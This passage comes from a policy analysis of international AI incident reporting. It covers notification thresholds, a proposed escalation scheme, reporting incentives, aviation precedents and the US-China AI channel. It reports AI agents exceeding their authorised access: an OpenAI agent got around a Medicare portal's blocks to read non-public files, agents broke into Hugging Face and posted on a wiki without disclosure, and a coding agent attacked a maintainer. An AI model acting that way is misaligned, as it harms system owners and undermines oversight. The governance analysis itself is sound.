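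Rules elsewhere have similar gaps. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no leading developer. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. They again found no duty across the sample to report near misses, and no way to count related incidents together when each is too small to report individually.

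### Thresholds for disease and nuclear accidents

Health officials have long had to decide which local events other countries need to know about. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, give them a short test in Annex 2:

1. Is the event's impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

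If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. States must report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, without applying this test.

Of the 16 possible combinations of answers, 11 lead to notification. The test therefore allows some false alarms in order to miss fewer events. Officials can also apply it before anyone knows the cause. For example, if babies fall seriously ill after drinking formula that the manufacturer has also exported, officials can answer yes to the questions on impact and spread before identifying the contaminant. But "serious" and "significant" have no numerical thresholds, so two careful officials can disagree.

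The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale grades events from 0 to 7. Level 0 events have no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Severity increases roughly tenfold with each level. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only events rated 7, and Three Mile Island was rated 5.

Raters score each event on harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radiation inside the plant, and how far the safety systems failed, and the event receives the highest of the three ratings. A near miss can therefore reach level 3 without exposing anyone to radiation, as a 1989 fire at Spain's Vandellòs plant did. Participating countries have agreed to tell the IAEA about events at level 2 or above, within 24 hours if possible.

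The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale works better for explaining an event to the public than for raising an alarm, because early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated Fukushima at 4, then raised it to 5 within about a week and to 7 only after a month. The binding 1986 convention on early notification uses a simpler trigger, a release of radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety.

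An AI version of the scale could be useful for near misses, but its designers would have to agree on which safeguards count. Nuclear engineers know what a reactor's safety systems are supposed to do, whereas AI developers combine safeguards such as safety training, filters, closed test environments and monitoring programs in different ways.

### A scheme for deciding when to warn other countries

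None of the AI rules above settles when one government should warn another. The US-China channel is meant for such warnings, but neither side has published its threshold. Gomez and colleagues have proposed that governments *escalate* incidents that need international coordination, issue an *alert* when sharing information or offering help would be enough, and *discard* the rest. Assessors would choose among these options by working through eight criteria in order.

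| Criterion | Question | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Was AI a cause, and how confident are the assessors? | Discard if it was not |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military AI? | Discard if it does |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? | Escalate, even without confirmed harm |
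| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with others within a set period? | Assess them together |
| 5. Harm | Is the harm in a recognised category, and is it at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | Escalate if criterion 6 is also met |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing the incident require international coordination? | Alert if the harm is below level 4 |
| 7. Irreversibility | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? | Counts separately towards escalation |
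| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? | Alert |

Several criteria come from older fields. The immediate triggers follow the WHO's list of diseases that states must always report. The pattern criterion follows EU rules for financial firms, which must combine computer failures that have the same root cause. To judge irreversibility, assessors ask in turn whether anyone can contain the incident, regain control, repair the technical damage and restore society to its earlier state.

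The researchers started with 27 possible criteria from AI regulation, incident databases and other fields. They kept the nine that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent and were practical to assess with the information likely to be available. They combined two of these into criterion 5. Of the other 18, they merged nine into the criteria they had kept and rejected the rest. They dropped intent, for example, because officials rarely know it early on, and because states must notify the WHO of an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. They also dropped novelty, although whether an event is "unusual or unexpected" is one of the four questions in the Health Regulations. They argued that the pattern and near-miss criteria already cover the part of novelty that matters.

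The researchers then applied the scheme to ten cases, varying the details to see when the result would change. Five cases led to escalation, including the Grok images and a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two led to alerts. In one of these, security researchers had found an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and reached about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. The harm was limited, but an attacker could have caused far more.

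The three discarded cases reveal some of the scheme's weaknesses. One, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. An uncertain cause is a poor reason to close a case that might involve a biological weapon, and the Health Regulations avoid this mistake. Assessors could keep such cases open for, say, 30 days while they look for evidence. The Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets was also discarded, because the scheme keeps existing exclusions for military systems.

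The severity scale was also hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok images were escalated because the combined harm was severe, even though the images did not reach level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. The result therefore depended partly on judgement. The scale has no good way to measure lost dignity or distress, or to add up moderate harm in several categories.

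One paper compares two ways of setting reporting thresholds. The AI Act's wording on fundamental rights is so general that a developer would have to work out which laws apply and what a breach would look like in its data. SB 53 has precise numbers, but a breach that affected 10,000 people and caused real psychological harm could fall far below them. The paper favors the EU's rules for financial firms, which use several moderate thresholds, such as disruption that affects 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours.

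Some harms don't occur as distinct events. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that counted as an incident, it would trigger a report every week, and officials would learn to ignore the reports. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level and reporting unusual changes, as banks do with fraud losses. For example, a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean more than 200,000 additional people at the same number of users. This would require developers to measure the same thing, which they currently don't.

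Ten cases are too few to show how often the scheme would miss incidents or raise false alarms, particularly since its designers chose the cases and judged the results. Gomez and Machado (2026) stress in a companion article, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, that triggers also depend on who has which data at each stage. For example, a government can't use a rule about stolen weights if only the developer can see the theft.

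### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal evaluation when it visited a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked its access to some information, but the agent got around the blocks and read non-public files, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese explained in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the model was unreleased.

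Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI said that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) noted that the incident may still have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

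Documents tabled in Australia's parliament show how slowly the government learned of the incident. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. The company reported it 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Prime Minister Albanese's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, and he announced it on 24 September.

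ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". A reporting deadline counted from the day of the breach would have passed before OpenAI knew about it, while one counted from the end of the company's investigation would have let OpenAI decide when the reporting period began. The EU and California avoid both problems by counting from awareness or discovery.

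### Who would have had to report it

Australian law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The Cyber Security Act (Australian Government, 2024) requires businesses to report ransomware payments but makes sharing information about significant cyber incidents voluntary. Australia's privacy law requires reports of serious breaches of personal data, but the duty falls on the organisation that held the data, and the agent apparently saw no personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

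The table shows how the other schemes apply to the same facts, assuming OpenAI became aware of the breach on 12 August. The last two rows are hypothetical because Gomez and colleagues' scheme is only a proposal and the Health Regulations don't cover AI.

| Scheme | Report required? | Recipient | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | No | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | EU AI Office, if it had qualified | No fixed date |
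| EU code of practice | Arguably | EU AI Office | 17 August |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | California's Office of Emergency Services, if it had qualified | 27 August, if it had qualified |
| Gomez and colleagues' scheme | Alert, possibly escalation | Other governments | None |
| The Health Regulations' four questions, adapted to AI | Yes | An international body | 24 hours after a government's assessment |

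Under the OECD's terms, the breach was an incident if unauthorised access counts as harm and a hazard if it doesn't. The breach fits the AI Act's definition less easily, because nobody died, no critical system stopped working and no known EU right was at stake. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could therefore argue over whether the exclusion covers an internal evaluation connected to the live internet.

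The EU code comes closest to requiring a report. OpenAI has signed it, and the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks. If this breach qualified, OpenAI should have reported it by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Australia. But a company could reasonably have doubted that the breach was "serious", and the victim's government later called it minor. The report would also have gone to the EU, and the code would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

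SB 53 probably would not have applied, because the incident caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage. The law's deception category concerns models that work against their own developer's controls, whereas this agent got around Australian blocks.

Gomez and colleagues' scheme would have produced at least an alert, because the breach revealed a weakness that could affect other countries. Whether the breach also called for escalation depends on what "loss of developer control" means. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", which could describe a loss of control or an ordinary malfunction. In the researchers' tests, a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work led only to an alert. They would probably have treated the Medicare breach the same way.

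The pattern criterion might have changed that result. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face that summer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported another case, in which researchers found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki and OpenAI later admitted that it had not publicly disclosed its agents' involvement. If the three cases had a common root cause, assessors would have judged their combined harm. However, only OpenAI had the records to connect the cases early.

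Using the health questions, an official could have answered no on serious impact but yes on whether the event was unexpected and whether it could spread. It could spread because copies of an agent can act in several countries at once. Those two yes answers would have been enough to require notification. Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September, so it would have had to notify by about 16 September, eight days before the public announcement. The United States could have notified other governments in August, but only if OpenAI had told it.

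On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One is to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The recommendations don't create a duty to report or set a start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Ministers plan to introduce legislation in 2027 that would provide for a regulator able to penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

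"Misaligned behaviour" would be a very broad trigger for reporting. If one agent run in a million went wrong, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, most of them about trivial failures inside a test environment. A narrower rule could require reports of any unauthorised access to a computer outside the developer's control, even if the agent took nothing. That rule would have covered the Medicare breach without anyone having to decide whether it was serious. A short deadline for a first notice also seems practical. When another agent hacked a system in New South Wales around the end of September, OpenAI alerted the state government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

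## Passing incident reports from developers to governments and across borders

Suppose an American developer discovers that one of its agents has broken into the network of a Chinese electricity company. The Chinese government will get an official warning only if the developer tells the US government and the US government passes the report on. If developers report half of such incidents and their government passes on half of those reports, the other government will be warned about a quarter of the incidents.

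### Why a developer would report itself

Reporting costs a developer something. Customers may leave, victims may sue, rivals may learn of a weakness, or a regulator may delay the next model. Call this loss L. The developer may also gain B, the value of the reports it gets from others in return. If it hides the incident, it avoids L and gives up B, but it pays a penalty H if someone finds out, which has probability p. Reporting is therefore worth B − L and hiding is worth −pH. A developer that cares only about its own interests reports when

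pH + B > L.

With invented values of L = 10, B = 2 and H = 50, p must exceed (10 − 2)/50, or 16%. Different clauses in a law or charter change that figure:

| Change | Clause that could cause it | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 16% |
| L falls from 10 to 5 | Confidentiality, anonymity, or a limit on using reports in enforcement | 6% |
| H rises from 50 to 100 | A larger penalty for silence | 8% |
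| B falls from 2 to 0 | Everyone receives reports, including those who never send any | 20% |
| H falls from 50 to 5 | A token penalty | None is high enough |

Confidentiality keeps a report away from the press and competitors, and a limit on enforcement stops a regulator from using a company's own report to punish it. But patients can't protect themselves against a breach that stays secret, and a limit on enforcement may let a careless developer escape punishment.

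The chance of discovery depends heavily on the incident. An electricity company may notice an intruder without being told, whereas only the developer's employees may know that an agent nearly escaped from a test environment. Near misses are therefore the most likely to go unreported, unless audits, logging rules or whistleblower protections raise the chance of discovery.

Actual penalties vary widely. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. If disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million, the fine wouldn't persuade it to report even if discovery were certain. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million. Leaving B aside, that company should report the incident and accept the $10 million loss if the chance of discovery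 is above about 1.7%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real threshold would be higher.

In the model, the developer already knows about the incident. In practice, a heavy penalty for hiding known incidents can make it safer for developers not to look for them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its lawyers might have advised against the review if the law had carried such a penalty. A law could require developers to keep and search their logs, or waive penalties for incidents they find and report themselves.

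### How aviation got pilots to report mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

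The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has aviation experts but no power over pilots, took over the collection. The FAA still pays for the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

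Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, whose analysts may phone them for details. The analysts then remove the names, stamp the date on the part of the form that identifies the sender, and return that part to the sender. The FAA's own rules bar it from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not show that the pilot was unqualified, and if the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years. The stamped slip lets pilots prove that they reported, even though NASA no longer knows who sent which report. In the model's terms, confidentiality lowers L. The waiver works like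 H, because a pilot who stays silent and gets caught faces a penalty that a report would have avoided.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. NASA alerts whoever can fix an urgent hazard and publishes the anonymised reports in a searchable database. Pilots seem to trust the promise, given the volume of reports, but nobody knows how many mistakes they don't report. Because reporting is voluntary, a jump in reports about one runway may mean that the runway has become more dangerous or only that more pilots there have heard of the system.

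Even a lot of incident data doesn't prevent accidents unless someone acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. In more than three years of earlier flight records, investigators found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner came within about one nautical mile of each other horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. The FAA had this data but had not moved the helicopter route.

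Founders of an AI incident-reporting system could copy the separation between the office that collects reports and the one that punishes. Anonymity would be harder to copy because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, and a description of what an agent did would often reveal whose agent it was. The system would therefore have to rely more on limits to enforcement. It could also take reports from individual engineers, much as NASA takes them from pilots and not from airlines. Engineers have less to lose from bad publicity than their company does, but they have reason to fear retaliation from it.

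### Warnings between AI companies

AI companies can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, such as a trick that gets past a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and *capabilities of concern*, meaning abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm.

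The agreement works mainly through B. A company that learns of a new jailbreak from a rival can fix its own model before anyone uses the jailbreak against it. Members can also see who contributes, which is easier among six companies than among sixty. But there is little public evidence of how often they use the agreement. Rivals have reason to withhold anything that reveals what an unreleased model can do, and competition law makes companies careful about what they tell one another.

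A warning can also go no further than the Forum's members. They agreed to inform one another, but the agreement doesn't oblige them to inform a government or a victim. News of the Medicare breach could have reached all of OpenAI's main American competitors without reaching Australia. Chinese developers don't belong to the Forum, so it can't replace a channel between the American and Chinese governments.

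### What Washington and Beijing hear from developers

Officials can use a channel to another government only if they have information to send. Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin argue in an October 2026 essay, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI Safety Channel Should Include"), that neither the US nor the Chinese government yet receives the information that the channel between them would carry.

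They point out that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. When they wrote, the White House accord with leading developers didn't require reports to regulators or set reporting deadlines. The signatories have since agreed on dates for audits and board reviews, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A task force called the Super Intelligence Force is designing ways for the government to receive reports of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, but it isn't a regulator, so another body would have to make reporting compulsory.

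The federal government required more reporting until January 2025, when President Trump revoked an order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. The order made developers of the largest models tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. It would not clearly have required them to report an AI agent's break-in at a foreign company, because it was mostly about what developers were building and how they had tested it.

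State law only partly fills the gap. The break-in at the Chinese electricity company would probably not count under California's SB 53 unless it injured someone or caused catastrophic damage. If it did, the report would go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may forward it to the federal government but doesn't have to. The law exempts such reports from public-records requests, which should make companies more willing to write frankly. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours, but its reports also go to the state. Either state could therefore hold a warning that diplomats in Washington haven't received and can't pass on.

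Beijing has more authority over its companies. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a relatively serious incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. But the rules are designed for failures of an operator's own network and attacks on it, so they fit less well when a developer's systems are working normally and its agent has broken into somebody else's.

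The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, has also recently required safety tests, ways to trace models, and protection against loss of control. According to Lee and Hedlin, China's problem is that authority and expertise are in different institutions. The regulator shares oversight with two ministries, the state planning commission and other agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's best models or inspect its logs. China also has no specialised central body like the American testing centre.

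The American centre has expertise but little money. Lee and Hedlin put its budget at $15 million a year, a higher figure than press reports give, and its British counterpart's at almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. On its current budget, the American centre would struggle to check many incident reports, even if a law required companies to send them.

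Open-weight models create a further gap that a reporting duty alone can't close. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see most of what people do with the model. If a criminal in a third country runs a Chinese open-weight model on rented computers and attacks a hospital, the developer has no logs to report from. The hospital or the company that rented out the computers is more likely to notice, so a good reporting system would accept reports from them too.

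Lee and Hedlin are right about the missing duties, but information sometimes moves without one. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and told the US government before the public, according to *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). The United States soon briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The administration and the companies agreed that the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat", in words quoted by CNA. However, the companies were reporting a research success, and L is much higher for an embarrassing accident. The example also doesn't show that the United States would warn China, which is not an ally.

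An international agreement can also come before the domestic rules it needs. The International Health Regulations, for example, oblige states to build the capacity to detect and report outbreaks. A US-China agreement could similarly commit each side to collect certain reports from its own developers. For the United States, Lee and Hedlin want binding rules for developers, and they want an industry body or government agency to choose and pay outside auditors. For China, they suggest that the internet regulator set reporting procedures while technical bodies check the evidence.

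### The US-China channel

The proposal for the channel became public on 20 September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. They discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Mistrust was an obstacle, as the two countries are competing to build the best models and American officials accuse Chinese companies of stealing AI technology. Bessent argued that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency" (quoted in *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents*, TechSpot, 2026).

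Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Each government's statement has one sentence on the channel. In the Chinese version, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House sentence is almost the same but uses the term "SI". Neither sentence defines an incident or specifies an office, a deadline or what a message should contain. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology in California, describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

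In October, technical teams from the US and China were working on the details, including how to respond to incidents and how to make the dialogue permanent, according to UA.News' *US and China discuss AI framework ahead of Xi-Trump meeting*, which cites the South China Morning Post. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

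EconoTimes reported that Bessent wanted either side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models. The warning would then come from the developer's home government. This would work in the electricity company example if the American government knew about the break-in. It would be less useful to a Chinese official who sees a strange intrusion and wants to ask whether an American agent is responsible.

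A near-confrontation in spring 2026 shows why governments need to ask each other questions as well as send warnings. TechSpot reported that American forces came close to intercepting a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely suggested that it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials rechecked the report and found that AI had written at least part of it. The United States could not have warned of the error before discovering it. It could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but might not have believed the answer.

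The closest thing to a public statement of the mechanism's purpose comes from people briefed on the plans, who told Reuters that it should stop AI incidents or misunderstandings from growing into national security crises (VOA, 2026). The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised the main difficulty in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He wrote that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate.

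Telling the victim that an incident was an accident would not be enough, because an attacker could say the same. Evidence that is hard to fake would help more. The sender could stop the agent while the victim watched, or supply the network addresses and passwords the agent had used, so that the victim could find every affected machine. But the logs that prove an accident may also reveal how capable the model is, which a rival would want to know.

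The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details about their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement.

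Shortly before Shenzhen, Reuters' sources said that the channel was not yet operating and that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* ("MI6 Proposes an AI Hotline with China") reported that in early December neither side had announced whether the channel had started. Direct contact between two senior officials who know each other can settle a misunderstanding quickly, but it is less useful in the middle of the night or after one of them has lost his job.

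Military crisis communication is separate. After the September summit, the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on it "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Security experts from both countries have proposed a dedicated military hotline so that neither side mistakes accidental AI activity for an attack, but as of September neither government had publicly endorsed it. If an incident begins as a civilian one, such as an intrusion into a port's computers, an officer may not know whether to use the civilian or the military line. A charter should therefore let messages on one line reach the other's staff.

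### What two nuclear agreements specify

The nuclear accident at Chernobyl happened early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government did not tell other countries until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. In response to this delay, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. It needed only three states' consent to enter into force, and did so within about a month.

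A year later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. The centers exchange written messages about missile launches and other military matters, and were not meant to replace the leaders' hotline. The table compares the two arrangements with what the American and Chinese governments have made public.

| | Early notification convention | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | US-China AI channel |
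|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety | Events listed in arms agreements, plus voluntary messages | "AI incidents", with no public definition |
| Contents | Time, place, cause, size and nature of the release, weather, measurements, protective steps | Standard formats for each type of notice | Not public |
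| Timing | "Forthwith", then updates | Set by each agreement; at least 24 hours before a ballistic missile launch | No public deadline |
| Contacts | National contact points and the IAEA, available at all hours | A centre in each capital, staffed around the clock | Not public |
| Legal form | Treaty | Binding agreement | Soft law |

Founders of an AI channel could adapt much of the convention's list of what to report. Instead of the size and nature of a release, the sender would give the model's version, the number of copies running, and the tools and passwords they have. Instead of the weather, which shows where radiation will go, the sender could list the networks the agents can reach. Protective steps would include ways to recognise and block the agents' traffic. An official could fill in much of this within hours and mark the rest as unknown.

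In June 2008 Slovenia alerted its neighbours to a coolant leak at the Krško nuclear power station, but it first used a form meant for exercises, so Austrian officials thought the alert was a drill. No radiation escaped. An AI incident channel would need regular drills to stay reliable, so it would also need to label them unmistakably as drills.

The convention doesn't penalize states that fail to report an accident, and this weakness matters more for AI. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that there had been an accident there, and no country notified the others of one. Even if Russia had admitted an accident, it could have argued that the convention didn't apply, since the levels elsewhere in Europe were too low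 to endanger health. The convention also lets each state decide whether to report nuclear weapons accidents.

Any country with monitoring stations can detect radiation and estimate where it came from, which makes p fairly high. But an AI agent may leave few traces, or traces that look like an ordinary criminal's. If the same convention applied to AI, it would therefore probably produce fewer reports.

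The Risk Reduction Centers have a better record of use, mostly because arms treaties gave them routine work. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in twelve years, or about six a day. Staff on each side knew the formats and could tell when something was unusual. This record supports the claim Kelly and colleagues make in their article's title, that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". A line reserved for serious incidents may go unused for a year, and the people handling its first message would then have no experience with it. Routine exchanges about planned tests or newly found weaknesses would give staff practice.

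The centres also show how much a communication line can help when relations are bad. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use them for questions about cyber incidents that raised national security concerns. In October 2016, the Obama administration reportedly used this link to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. The Russians gave a noncommittal answer. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START and stopped sending the treaty's notifications, but said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

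American officials have had a similar problem with Beijing. After a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries had had a defence telephone link since 2008. An agreement could require a duty officer to acknowledge every message within, say, an hour. That wouldn't make anyone want to talk, but the sender would at least know that the message had arrived.

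### When a government would pass on a warning

The reporting model also applies to governments, though its terms take different values. For a government, L includes embarrassment, harm to a leading company and the exposure of intelligence sources. No court will fine a government for staying silent, but the consequences could be far worse than a fine if the other country discovers the intrusion and mistakes it for an attack.

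Suppose L is still 10 and B is 2. If the misunderstanding would do harm of H = 100, the government should send a warning when the chance of discovery exceeds 8%. Suppose instead that an agent nearly escapes from an American laboratory, and that the United States would suffer mild embarrassment, say H = 5, if China found out. The government would keep quiet even if discovery were certain, because 5 + 2 is less than 10.

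The US-China channel is therefore most likely to carry warnings about incidents that have already affected the other country. The two governments would need separate incentives to report near misses, such as a rule that neither side may use a report for public criticism or trade sanctions. They could also exchange near misses in batches, perhaps every three months, with company names removed. If each side listed twenty weaknesses, neither would be very embarrassed, and B would rise because both would have something to learn.

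Other countries need warnings too. Wickham reports in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* that Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called on 5 December for crisis hotlines and incident reporting between the West and China. She said the two sides "need not agree on everything" to do this. But if each pair of governments set up its own hotline, a country with few diplomats and no AI developers would probably be among the last to get one.

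Under the nuclear convention, a state can send its notice through the IAEA, which must pass it to countries the accident may affect and to any member that asks. No international body does this for AI. If an American agent got into a hospital network in Ghana, the US-China channel would not help even if it worked perfectly, and the hospital would depend on the developer or the US government deciding to contact it.

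## Powers to set standards and check compliance

A government that receives a warning about an AI agent has no say in how the developer tests its next agent. It can gain that say through an international body only if the body's charter lets it set rules or check compliance. The table lists five powers a charter can grant.

| Power | What the body needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publish advice | Experts and access to evidence | Governments and companies ignore it |
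| Set standards | Technical committees and a quick way to update the rules | The standard falls behind the technology, or members adopt it only on paper |
| Audit states | Trained auditors, and members that open their laws, records and offices to them | A state has good laws but supervises its companies badly |
| Inspect companies | Access to models, logs and premises, secure facilities, and a host state that consents | The host state refuses, or inspectors don't know what to ask for |
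| Impose consequences | Members willing to bear the cost of a trade ban or similar measure | Powerful members protect themselves and their friends |

A body can have one of the later powers without all the earlier ones. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has no founding treaty and doesn't inspect banks. But its members assess one another's laws, and it publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses. Foreign banks then become wary of customers from those countries, so a listed country can lose a lot of business without anyone fining it.

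Inspecting AI companies is especially difficult because few states host the leading ones. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, the lawyer Nighat Dad told Stokel-Walker (2026) that the "brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

### How ICAO audits states

ICAO sets standards and audits states, while national authorities certify airlines, pilots and aircraft. Its governing council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object, and a state that won't follow it must tell ICAO how its own rules differ.

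States can therefore opt out openly, but this may be expensive. Under the Chicago Convention, states have to accept one another's licences and airworthiness certificates only if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If a country's rules fall below those standards, others may keep its airlines out.

According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its audits cover the laws, resources and supervisory capacity of its 193 member states, but not airlines or airports. The members agreed to the safety audits in 1997. In the cycle that ended in 2010, ICAO conducted about 40 audits a year, auditing every state at least once. Donoghue (2010), in *A New Approach*, reported that this cycle was costly and gave every country equal attention. ICAO then moved to continuous monitoring, which takes account of where the risks are. An AI auditor would have even more reason to avoid a fixed cycle,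 because most of its visits would be to countries without a leading developer, and several generations of models could appear between visits to the United States.

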